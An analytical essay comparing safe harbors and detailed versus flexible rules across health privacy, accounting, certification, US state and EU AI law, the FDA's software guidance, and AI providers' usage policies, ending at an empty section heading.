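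Many hospitals still choose the list. A technician can apply it without outside help, and an auditor can check the result. The expert costs money, takes time and produces an opinion that a regulator could later dispute. After a leak, a manager would have to explain choosing the expert but not following the list. Most of the harm from the missing dates falls on researchers, just as the harm in Texas fell on pupils.

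The list removes much of the risk. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that a full date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code single out 87% of Americans, and the list breaks up that combination. In 2010, Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin calculated that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's population would be unique in data that complied with the list. The range was 10% to 60% for a looser format that keeps dates and postal codes, which researchers can use under contract. In a test for the US government, a team took about 15,000 hospital records that complied with the list, tried to match them with commercial data, and correctly identified two patients.

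These are averages for ordinary hospital records, and some data are more revealing. In 2017, Sweeney and colleagues took data from an environmental health study of homes in two Californian communities and cut it down to what the list allows. They could still name about a quarter of the participants. The sample was small and the communities were known, which made the task easier than it would be for most hospital data. But the study also contained facts about people's homes, which the list does not mention.

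A fixed list can miss details that identify a patient. A patient's notes may describe "the only midwife in the village" without using any of the 18 identifiers on HIPAA's safe harbor list. The safe harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. This condition should catch such phrases, but a hospital that never looks for them doesn't have the knowledge. The safe harbor thus gives careful hospitals a reason not to test their own data. The problem is bigger for free text than for the tables of codes and dates that the list suits best, and hospitals now have more reason to share free text because AI developers can use it.

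### Lawsuits over detailed accounting rules

A detailed rule can work like a safe harbor even where no law grants protection, though American accountants have long disagreed about whether it does. Some think a company can defend itself when shareholders sue by showing that it met a numerical test. Others think a detailed rule gives the shareholders' lawyers a list of things to look for.

*Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation*, by Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, examined securities class actions, in which shareholders sue together over misleading accounts. These lawsuits were less common where the accounting rules were more detailed, which supports the first view, but their outcomes did not differ. The University of Iowa's *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation* presented the result as a warning, because American regulators were then considering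 a move to the less detailed international rules.

Detail may still be useful once a case begins, despite the equal outcomes, because shareholders' lawyers choose which cases to bring. If a detailed rule persuades them to drop the weak ones, the cases that remain should end much as other cases do.

Cause and effect are harder to establish because rule-makers don't add detail at random. Donelson and colleagues' *Explaining Rules-Based Characteristics in US GAAP* links detail to litigation risk and complex transactions. If companies and auditors press for detail where they expect lawsuits, detailed areas should have more lawsuits than others, which makes the finding that they have fewer more striking. But the researchers warn that they could not fully separate the detail of a rule from the complexity of the transactions it covers.

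A later result from the same group is another reason not to rely too much on detailed rules. Some accounting rules require "fair value", an estimate of what an asset would sell for today, which often takes a good deal of judgement. Auditors and managers worried that this would invite lawsuits, but Ashraf, Donelson and colleagues, in *Fair Value Accounting Standards and Securities Litigation*, found that these rules carry relatively little litigation risk. Apparently a company can be fairly safe from shareholder lawsuits without a numerical test to point to, at least when the claim would be fraud and an honest estimate is a good defence.

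### When a private company sells the certificate

Some protection comes from a certifier rather than a regulator. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified privacy practices. The seal was mainly a signal to customers, but TRUSTe also ran a programme that counted as a legal safe harbor under American children's privacy law.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam and harmful downloads, to compare certified sites with others. By those ratings, 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites. Sites with BBBOnline, a stricter competing seal, did better.

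An unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust. If the certifier doesn't check carefully, sites like the unknown one have the most reason to apply. TRUSTe had little reason to check carefully because, as Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points out, certifiers of this kind collected a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away.

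TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. That is a fair objection to any claim that the checks were meaningless, though a 12% failure rate is weak evidence that the right applicants failed. TRUSTe was also judging privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor tested for spam and malicious software, so a site could pass one and fail the other. But visitors who saw a "trust" seal were unlikely to make that distinction. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

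The same incentives would arise if an AI law protected any deployer that bought a certificate from a private auditor. The deployers with the worst systems would gain most from the protection, and they would look for the least demanding auditor. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing each deployer's auditor, or by testing a sample of certified systems and publishing each auditor's failures.

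### Following a risk framework in Texas and Colorado

American states have tried to give AI deployers a safe harbor tied to the AI Risk Management Framework, which many deployers already use. The framework, published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations on how to find, measure and reduce the risks of AI systems. It is voluntary, and NIST did not write it as a test that a firm could pass or fail.

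The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its main protection, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it "discovers a violation of this chapter" in certain ways, including through feedback from other people, its own testing, or following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or with another recognised framework.

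Under the statute, substantial compliance with the framework is a condition attached to one of the ways of discovering a violation. A deployer that follows the framework perfectly may therefore have no safe harbor if it learns of a violation only when the attorney general writes to it. Lawyers often summarise this more generously; DLA Piper (2025), for example, lists substantial compliance as a protection in itself.

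Only the attorney general can bring these cases, and must give a firm 60 days' notice before suing. If the firm corrects the violation and documents the correction in that time, the attorney general cannot sue. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the firm could have cured, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

The protection also matters less than it seems to because the Act prohibits so little. It bans AI systems that a firm deploys "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and unequal results alone do not prove intent. An employer whose hiring tool accidentally rejects more women has probably not broken this law. It may have broken a federal one, but the Texas safe harbor does not protect against federal claims. Testing software also seldom reveals a firm's own intent to discriminate, although it might reveal an employee's. Insurers already subject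 to laws on unfair discrimination are exempt from the ban, and federally insured banks satisfy it by complying with banking law.

No court appears to have applied the safe harbor yet. When one does, it will have to decide what "substantially complies" means for a voluntary document with hundreds of suggestions. A firm can tell whether it is above or below a 43% debt ratio, but a firm that has adopted most of NIST's suggestions doesn't know whether it qualifies. This safe harbor therefore replaces some of the uncertainty about the law with uncertainty about the framework.

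Colorado attached its protection to a much heavier duty. Its 2024 law required deployers to use "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), deployers could demonstrate that care with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. This protection was far more valuable than the Texan one to a bank worried about its credit-scoring model.

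The promise will never take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The 2024 law was due to begin on 30 June 2026, after a delay, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the yearly assessments. It requires documentation and transparency, and gives consumers certain rights, when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

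The replacement also removed the defences that firms could have raised under the old law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says this matters less than it appears. A firm has less need of a defence once the duty is gone, though ordinary discrimination law still applies and never included the NIST protection. Deployers that built programmes around the NIST framework in 2025 to qualify for Colorado's protection can no longer get it, but the programmes may still be useful in Texas or for catching bad decisions.

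### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU's safe harbor is narrower than Colorado's was, because it protects the provider of a high-risk system and not the deployer. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that follows technical standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" and only once the EU has published a reference to the standards in its Official Journal. A provider may prove compliance another way, but it then has to explain its choices.

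A bank that buys a credit-scoring system benefits indirectly from the safe harbor. It can ask for a system built to the technical standards and expect instructions that match them. But the presumption of conformity does not cover the bank's own duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system, so the provider's conformity does not show that the bank used the system properly.

The presumption doesn't fully protect even the provider. A national authority can require the provider to act if it finds that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including when the system complies with the Act and has a certificate. The presumption therefore protects providers less than the qualified mortgage protects lenders, where a borrower's claim fails once the lender proves that the loan met the safe harbor's criteria.

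Nobody has tested the presumption for high-risk AI, since those duties begin only in December 2027 and most of the technical standards are late. But the EU has used the same kind of presumption for other products for decades, including building materials. An Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and walls cracked because the rock contained a mineral that swells, and the builder sued the supplier for breach of contract. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the presumption attached to a harmonised technical standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was of acceptable quality under Irish sales law.

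The case concerned an older law on construction products, so a court might treat the AI Act differently. But the reasoning would also apply if a borrower sued a bank for breach of contract, or if a bank sued the supplier of its scoring system. The court could accept that the system met every technical standard and still find that it was not good enough for whoever relied on it.

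## Why do firms that want clarity oppose detailed rules?

A detailed mandate usually takes away the freedom a safe harbor leaves firms to comply in other ways, and firms that have complained of vague law often fight the mandate when it arrives. TheCityUK's members had a mild form of this dispute when they disagreed about whether the FCA should publish even non-binding examples. The disputes were fiercer in the United States when regulators replaced flexible duties with detailed ones for health data, financial data and medical software.

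### Patient records and the clinic's right to decide

The HIPAA Security Rule of 2003 requires American hospitals, doctors' practices, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them to protect that data when it is electronic. It labels many security measures either "required" or "addressable". Organisations must adopt the required measures, but may first consider whether an addressable one is reasonable and appropriate in their circumstances. If they decide against it, they must write down why, and adopt an equivalent alternative if that would be reasonable.

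Encryption is addressable, so a small clinic with an old server in a locked room might record that encryption would make the server too slow, and rely instead on the lock and a short list of authorised users.

In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed ending this choice. Its *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would make nearly every measure mandatory. The clinic would have to encrypt its records and use multi-factor authentication, which requires staff to give a second proof of identity besides a password. It would also have to keep an inventory of its equipment and software and map how patient data moves between them. A hospital that summarises records with a language model would have to list the tool and trace where the records go. Organisations would have about eight months from publication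 of the final rule to comply.

HHS estimated that the rule would cost about $9.3 billion in the first year, according to the National Law Review. HHS calculated that the rule would break even if it cut the number of people affected by data breaches by 7% to 16%.

In February 2025 several hospital groups and an association of hospital technology chiefs asked the new Trump administration to withdraw the proposal. They objected to the cost and the short deadline, and argued that it conflicted with a 2021 law that tells HHS to consider the recognised security practices an organisation already follows when deciding on penalties. The hospitals had invested in the flexibility that law gave them, and the proposal would have taken it away. *HIPAA Security Rule Proposed Changes in 2025* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that HHS might be going too far by requiring encryption in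 practically all cases.

The companies that make electronic record systems complained that parts of the proposal were too vague. It would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" and encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards", but HHS did not name any source. Their trade body, the EHR Association, argued in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that this left organisations to guess, and pointed out that HHS had named specific technical publications in earlier guidance.

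A vendor has to build one product for thousands of hospitals, so it wants to know exactly which kind of encryption to build. It loses little if hospitals can no longer choose to go without encryption, but each hospital then has to pay to install it on every old machine.

The vendors' solution also shows how detail goes out of date. They want HHS to name a set of healthcare security practices that a government and industry programme maintains under a 2015 law. But the EHR Association itself notes that the programme last updated its main publications in 2023 and has issued nothing new since 2024.

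HHS had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026. The EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) reports that HHS has since moved the project to its list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027. The old rule remains in force, and the clinic can still decide about its server.

### Car dealers and the cost of a list

The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule protects customer data at financial firms that banking regulators don't supervise, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and car dealers that arrange loans. For almost 20 years it mainly required them to run a security programme suited to their size and risks. In October 2021 the FTC voted three to two to replace that approach.

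The new version lists specific controls. Firms must encrypt customer data, use multi-factor authentication, control who has access, keep an inventory of data, test their defences and write a plan for responding to attacks. They must also put in charge one "Qualified Individual" who reports to the board. Kelley Drye's *GLBA Safeguards Gets a Makeover*, a law firm's summary, notes that firms with data on fewer than 5,000 customers are exempt from some of the requirements, though they still have to encrypt customer data.

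The two commissioners who voted against the change, Phillips and Wilson (2021), argued against detailed rules in *Joint Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson*. They thought the record did not show that the old rule was failing, since many of the security lapses the FTC had cited happened at companies the rule did not cover. The FTC had borrowed much of the new text from rules that New York's financial regulator adopted in 2016, and nobody had measured whether those rules worked.

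They also found it ironic that the FTC ordered firms to assess their own risks and then told them which precautions to take first. Suppose a dealer finds that its greatest risk is staff who fall for emails from people posing as customers. If the dealer has $30,000 to spend and the controls the FTC named cost $28,000, it has $2,000 left for training.

The cost falls harder on small firms because much of it doesn't depend on size. Suppose a dealer with 6,000 customers spends $42,000 on the named controls, and a lender with two million customers spends ten times as much. The dealer pays $7 per customer and the lender pays 21 cents. Phillips and Wilson warned that small firms would lose ground to large ones, and noted that New York had exempted many more small firms from its most expensive requirements.

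Some of the evidence they quoted came from the industry and needs careful reading. In a 2016 survey, heads of security at financial firms estimated that their teams spent about 40% of their time on compliance. One firm held 91 internal meetings to work out how a single new regulatory document fitted its existing programme. These figures measure the burden of answering to many regulators at least as much as the burden of detailed rules. A firm could also need many meetings to interpret a vague document.

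The FTC did leave some room for judgement by letting a firm use an alternative to encryption if its Qualified Individual approves it in writing. The American Council on Education, whose member universities fall under the rule because they handle student loans, doubted that this "pressure release valve" would help much. Whoever signs the approval risks being blamed and gains little, like the lawyer asked to approve the insurer's claims tool.

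HHS worried about the reverse of this prediction. Hospitals could also skip encryption if they wrote down their reasons, and HHS thought too many had skipped it. In a 2021 survey of healthcare security staff, only half said their organisations encrypted data in transit throughout. Firms can therefore overuse an exception that requires written reasons, or be too afraid to use it, depending on whether the person who signs expects anyone to check.

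In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan Joined by Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2021), the majority argued that information security had become far more complex since the FTC first wrote the rule. They relied partly on the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which exposed data on about 147 million people. Phillips and Wilson replied that a credit bureau's failure is weak evidence of what a small lender needs. Even Consumer Reports, which broadly supported the changes, was unsure whether they would have prevented the Equifax breach.

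Little evidence has appeared since to settle the matter. The FTC postponed the hardest requirements from December 2022 to June 2023 after reports that firms could not find enough qualified staff, so the warnings about small firms had some basis. Since May 2024, firms have had to tell the FTC about breaches that affect at least 500 customers. These reports will eventually provide useful numbers, but there is no matching count from before the detailed rule, and no public study appears to have compared the two periods.

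Phillips and Wilson also feared that the list would become outdated. They cited the technology company Cisco, which expected that multi-factor authentication would one day be an inadequate baseline but that firms using it would still comply. Yet HHS proposed the same control as recently as 2025, nine years after New York adopted it. Broad security measures seem to age more slowly than the critics assumed, though particular versions, such as codes sent by text message, have aged faster.

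### A heart-risk score that changed status

Software that helps doctors make decisions may or may not be a medical device. If it is, its maker generally needs the FDA's permission to sell it, so a hospital that buys AI tools has a strong interest in the answer. Congress tried to draw the boundary in December 2016 by excluding software that meets four conditions. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets them out, the software must:

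- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors
- work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published clinical guidelines
- support a health professional or give the professional recommendations
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued two drafts before publishing final guidance in September 2022, almost six years after the law. It read the third condition narrowly, treating software as a device if it gave one answer instead of a list of options or calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. Epstein Becker Green's *Trade Group Pushes Back on FDA’s Clinical Decision Support Guidance* describes how this brought more predictive tools under the device rules, including alerts for stroke and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

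The Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw its 2022 guidance on clinical decision software. It argued that the agency had gone beyond the law and would harm patients by discouraging useful software (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). The coalition's members included developers "that have been traditionally unregulated" (FDAnews, *Coalition Challenges FDA’s Clinical Decision Software Guidance*). These companies could reasonably treat themselves as outside the boundary of regulation while it was vague, but the guidance clarified it in a way they opposed.

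The petitioners asked the FDA for wording as specific as the text they opposed, not a return to vagueness. MedTech Dive reports that they wanted the agency to state that software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency alone does not make software a device. Mayo Clinic and Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, told the same publication that the clarity helped. A company already prepared for FDA review loses little when its competitors have to go through review too.

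The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. The revision changed the treatment of a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. After 2016 its maker could argue that the tool only supported the doctor. From September 2022 it counted as a device because it produced a risk score. Since January 2026 it has fallen under "enforcement discretion", which means it still fails the third condition but the FDA does not intend to apply the device rules to it.

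| Software | From September 2022 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The heart-risk tool | Device | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| The same tool, also using genetic variants of unproven relevance | Device | Device, and the FDA enforces the rules |
| The same tool, predicting the next 24 hours | Device | Device, and the FDA enforces the rules |
| An alert for sepsis | Device | Device, and the FDA enforces the rules |

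The FDA's current position favors the tool's maker but gives little assurance that it will last. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unclear why the FDA did not decide that such tools meet the condition, and note that it can withdraw its enforcement discretion later. The FDA also made the change without asking for public comment, so it could presumably reverse it just as quickly.

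The new examples leave gaps as well. A prediction for the next 24 hours is too urgent to qualify. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides by FDA staff (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), includes a tool that does qualify, which estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. The maker of a tool that predicts heart risk one month ahead has to guess which example it resembles.

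Patients could have benefited from the stricter reading. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers found that a widely used sepsis alert, which the FDA had not reviewed, missed about two-thirds of patients who developed sepsis. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, welcome much of the revision but ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of safety for risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

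They also describe a reason not to ask a regulator for clarity, which is that a firm in a grey area may be the only one that has to follow the answer. The FDA revised its policy on wellness gadgets on the same day. Before that, small and cautious companies sometimes asked the agency about products that resembled features on large technology companies' watches, and learned that theirs were medical devices, while the large companies kept selling.

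### Counting computing power

Numerical thresholds for AI models ought to age faster than almost any other rule. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, but does not define them by a number. The Commission supplied one in guidelines, based on how many arithmetic operations the developer used to train the model. For the most common kind of language model, the usual estimate is:

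operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations (a 6 followed by 22 zeros).

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, reports that the Commission proposed a threshold of 10²² operations for general-purpose models early in 2025. The final guidelines of July 2025 raised it to 10²³ and count only models that can generate text, speech, images or video, as the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains. The one-billion-parameter model was therefore a general-purpose model under the draft but not under the final version. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice*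 reports that the Commission's own examples of small models ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations, so some fall below the final threshold and others above it.

Deployers care more about a second threshold, which determines when a company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the guidelines, this generally happens if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

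Suppose the car insurer takes a model with eight billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it further on a million old claims. Training the original took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the limit is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. If each claim is 1,000 tokens long and the insurer trains on them three times, it uses 6 × 8 billion × 3 billion, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. That is 0.02% of the original, and the insurer would have to do roughly 1,700 times as much to reach the limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most such changes fall outside the test. Even a company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own modification.

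The insurer therefore gets a clear answer that it can check with simple arithmetic. It is less clear that the number measures the right thing. The test is a proxy for a "significant change" in what the model can do or the risks it poses, and developers have learned to make large changes with little computing time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 with about a twentieth of V3's computing time. The model's score on a difficult school mathematics contest rose from about 39% to 80%. DeepSeek was modifying its own model, but another company could have done the same and stayed far below the one-third threshold.

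The 10²³ threshold covers more companies over time, while the other threshold misses more of the changes that matter. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's main training run, which used roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at $5.6 million. At that price, 10²³ operations cost about $170,000, which many start-ups can afford, and each fall in the price of computing lets smaller firms cross the threshold.

The critics are right that such numbers go out of date, and the first one changed tenfold before the duties began in August 2025. But the Commission could change it that quickly because it was in guidelines instead of the Act, and the guidelines include a section on reviewing and updating them (European Commission, 2025). There is little public evidence of how many companies have crossed either threshold since.

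### When organisations ignore a flexible duty

Regulators complain that many organisations treat flexibility as permission to do nothing. HHS audited 166 healthcare organisations and 41 of their contractors in 2016 and 2017. Only 14% of the organisations and 17% of the contractors were substantially meeting their duty to analyse the risks to patient data, and 94% of the organisations and 88% of the contractors fell short on managing those risks. These results are much stronger evidence of a failing rule than the FTC had.

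A court then made the flexible wording harder to enforce. HHS had fined the M.D. Anderson cancer centre in Texas $4.3 million for losing patient data on an unencrypted laptop and two memory sticks. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the fine, holding that the rule required "a mechanism" for encryption but did not specify how well it had to work. The court thought a hospital might satisfy the rule by having employees sign an agreement to encrypt their portable devices. HHS disagrees with that reading and cites the case as a reason to spell out the duty. In 2013 HHS had rejected a request to abolish the "addressable" category, partly because it believed everyone understood the rule.

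The audits support detailed rules less directly than they seem to. Risk analysis and risk management were already "required", so organisations were ignoring duties they could not opt out of. Abolishing the "addressable" category would not have changed those results. The proposed inventory and data map might help, because an inspector can see at once whether they exist but has to judge whether a risk analysis is "accurate and thorough".

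HHS also says that most existing obligations would not change substantially, because it would generally be reasonable for organisations to encrypt patient data already. If so, much of the $9.3 billion would pay for work they should have done years ago. Some would pay for new paperwork, and some would fall on clinics that had sound reasons for a different approach. We can't tell from the estimate how much falls into each category.

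Stricter wording would matter most if HHS also inspected more often. The US has hundreds of thousands of healthcare organisations, and in 2023 HHS reached seven settlements over possible violations of the Security Rule. One of the organisations that settled had not noticed an intruder in its network for 20 months.

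## How specific should AI companies' rules for their customers be?

AI companies can change their rules much faster than regulators because they don't have to consult the public or defend each clause in court. The US health department proposed stricter security rules for hospitals in January 2025 and hopes to finish them in July 2027, while OpenAI announced a revised usage policy on 21 October 2026 and put it into force 30 days later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ended up with very different rules.

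### A hospital assistant under three policies

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant to read messages patients send through its website. One patient writes that their chest has felt tight since last night and asks whether to take another blood pressure tablet. The assistant could explain what the tablets do, rate how urgent the message is, and draft a reply about the dose.

Anthropic almost names this case in the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. It lists interpreting a person's symptoms for triage and advising on a dose as high-risk uses. For both, someone with relevant training, and a licence if the law requires one, must "meaningfully review" the output before it reaches the patient or the hospital acts on it. The hospital must also tell the patient that it used AI, even if a nurse has checked the reply. Neither requirement applies to a general explanation of the tablets, as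 long as the assistant doesn't relate it to the patient's situation.

OpenAI leaves more to the hospital's judgment. It forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in medicine without human review, and to offer tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional. The reply about the dose clearly needs a professional. The urgency rating is harder to judge because a nurse might read only the messages that the assistant rates as urgent, and the hospital has to decide whether anyone has then reviewed the others.

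Google has the bluntest rule. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developers to use its models "in clinical practice" or to provide medical advice, no matter who checks the output. A hospital that buys from Google's cloud business has a different contract. Google's general policy, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), bans automated decisions made "without human supervision" in fields such as healthcare if they seriously harm people's rights. TechCrunch's *Google says customers can use its AI in ‘high-risk’ domains* (2024) reported that clause as permission to use the models in such fields under human supervision. A hospital that read only the general policy could therefore build something that the developer terms forbid.

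| Question for the hospital | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (developer terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the assistant explain a medicine in general terms? | Yes, with no review | Yes | Unclear inside a hospital |
| May it rate urgency? | Yes, after qualified review | Yes, with human review if the step is high-stakes | No |
| May it draft advice on a dose? | Yes, after qualified review | Yes, if a licensed professional is appropriately involved | No |
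| Must the hospital tell the patient about the AI? | Yes | No general duty | No general duty |

The order changes for a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. Anthropic requires review of every credit decision, including approvals. It waives review when an insurer pays a claim in full, but the difference makes sense because a loan can ruin a borrower who can't repay it. Google's clause covers only decisions that harm the customer, so it seems to allow automatic approvals. OpenAI's clause covers steps that "materially affect" a person's interests, which includes both granting and refusing a loan.

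Anthropic's exclusions also show how detailed rules create boundaries that companies can work around. A bank needs no review if the model only applies a fixed formula and "exercises no judgment about the individual". Suppose the bank's formula approves anyone whose debts are below 40% of income, and the model reads the income from an applicant's documents. The model can simply copy a salaried teacher's income, but for a musician with irregular earnings it has to decide which payments count as income, and that decision determines whether the loan is approved. The bank could describe both cases as applying a formula, much as airlines once described long leases as rentals.

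### Losing access on suspicion

A provider's main sanction is to cut the customer off. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares Anthropic's old and new rules and finds that the company used to act if it learned of a violation, and can now act if it suspects one. Anthropic also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use. It now tells customers that a block by its automatic safeguards is not by itself a sign that they broke the rules.

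These changes have opposing effects. A hospital that loses access to the AI model suffers the same loss whether its staff skipped one review or all of them. Cutting off access therefore works like the flat penalty that makes a cautious firm overspend in Calfee and Craswell's economic model. Warnings and limits let Anthropic match the sanction to the violation, which should reduce excessive caution. But acting on suspicion means more innocent customers will face some sanction.

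OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary, and lets customers appeal. According to Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company notifies users once it confirms a violation, may restrict repeat violators, and includes an appeal link in the restriction notice. Anthropic's policy doesn't describe an appeal process, though its help centre has offered a form for contesting a ban. None of the three companies promises business customers time to move their patients or borrowers to another system before access ends.

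### How customers read the changes

In October 2025, OpenAI merged its separate rules for different services and barred the "provision of tailored advice" in fields that need a licence, such as law and medicine, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, many users wrongly concluded that the chatbot would stop answering legal and medical questions. The clause didn't specify whether the provider of the advice was the person typing, the company that built a product on the model, or ChatGPT itself.

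Lawyers for businesses read the same sentence as a duty on their clients. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note for organisations that deploy AI, pointed out that Anthropic had made a similar change two months earlier and that both companies emphasised human oversight. The 2026 version makes clear that the clause applies to people who build or offer tools that advise others, so it covers a company that sells a rash checker but not someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash. OpenAI still does not define "appropriate involvement", so the company has to decide whether a doctor must see every answer or only approve the design.

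Anthropic went through a similar sequence. In August 2025, its *Usage Policy update* limited the review and disclosure requirements to output that consumers see, excluding dealings between businesses. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that the company also dropped a blanket ban on political content, which users said had hindered legitimate research and writing. The November 2026 text replaced seven broad high-risk categories with eleven named ones. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the revision as clarification and said it drew on customer feedback.

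The word "clarification" understates the effect on some deployers. In 2025, an employer whose recruiters ranked job applicants with Claude could have argued that the duties did not apply because only staff saw the ranking. The new list explicitly includes ranking candidates. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, Cornelißen (2026) warns that customers and a firm's own lawyers can now hold the firm to whatever the text explicitly states. Cornelißen finds the list of exclusions just as useful, since a team can point to it when a lawyer wants to stop a harmless feature. Publishers also benefited, because Anthropic took automatically generated articles off the high-risk list.

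### What a provider must disclose in the EU

The hospital can learn from a usage policy what it may do with a model, but little about how well the model does it. The AI Act fills part of this gap by requiring providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must describe the tasks the model is meant for, the usage policy, the size and format of the inputs the model accepts, how to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of its training data.

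The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed in 2025, turns these duties into a standard form. Signatories also agree to answer requests for further information that a company needs to integrate the model, normally within 14 days. This deadline is usefully precise, because a software company can tell on the fifteenth day that its supplier has missed it.

The documentation goes to whoever builds the system. If the hospital buys a finished assistant from a software company, only the software company can ask OpenAI for the form. The Act also doesn't require the documentation to include error rates for any particular use. A hospital that wants to know how often the model underrates chest pain will have to test it on old messages, or make the software company do so.

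The hospital may also take on more duties than it expects. Under the Act, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as triage of emergency patients, becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not put its system to high-risk use. A flat ban like Google's might therefore protect a company both from lawsuits by hospitals that ignore the ban and from having to help them. Permission with conditions puts a greater burden on a provider than a ban does, and this probably affects which one it writes.

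### How contracts pass the loss along

All three companies make the customer responsible for the result. Anthropic holds the qualified reviewer responsible for the accuracy of what the patient receives, and Google makes customers "solely responsible" for what its agents do. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for AI companies to shift the burden of claims to users.

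Software contracts also commonly cap what a supplier owes, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the assistant tells a patient to double a dose and the hospital has to pay €400,000. The hospital's contract lets it recover at most €100,000 from the software company, which can recover at most €30,000 from the model provider. If both recover the maximum, the hospital pays €300,000, the software company €70,000 and the provider €30,000, although the error began in the provider's model. This division has some logic because the hospital is the best placed of the three to check a reply before it goes out, but it is also the least able to fix the model.

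New EU law will limit this practice. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a directive that treats software as a product. It lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective system for injury, property damage or data loss, regardless of contract terms. The directive does not compensate borrowers whom a bank's model wrongly rejects.

### Researchers who test models without permission

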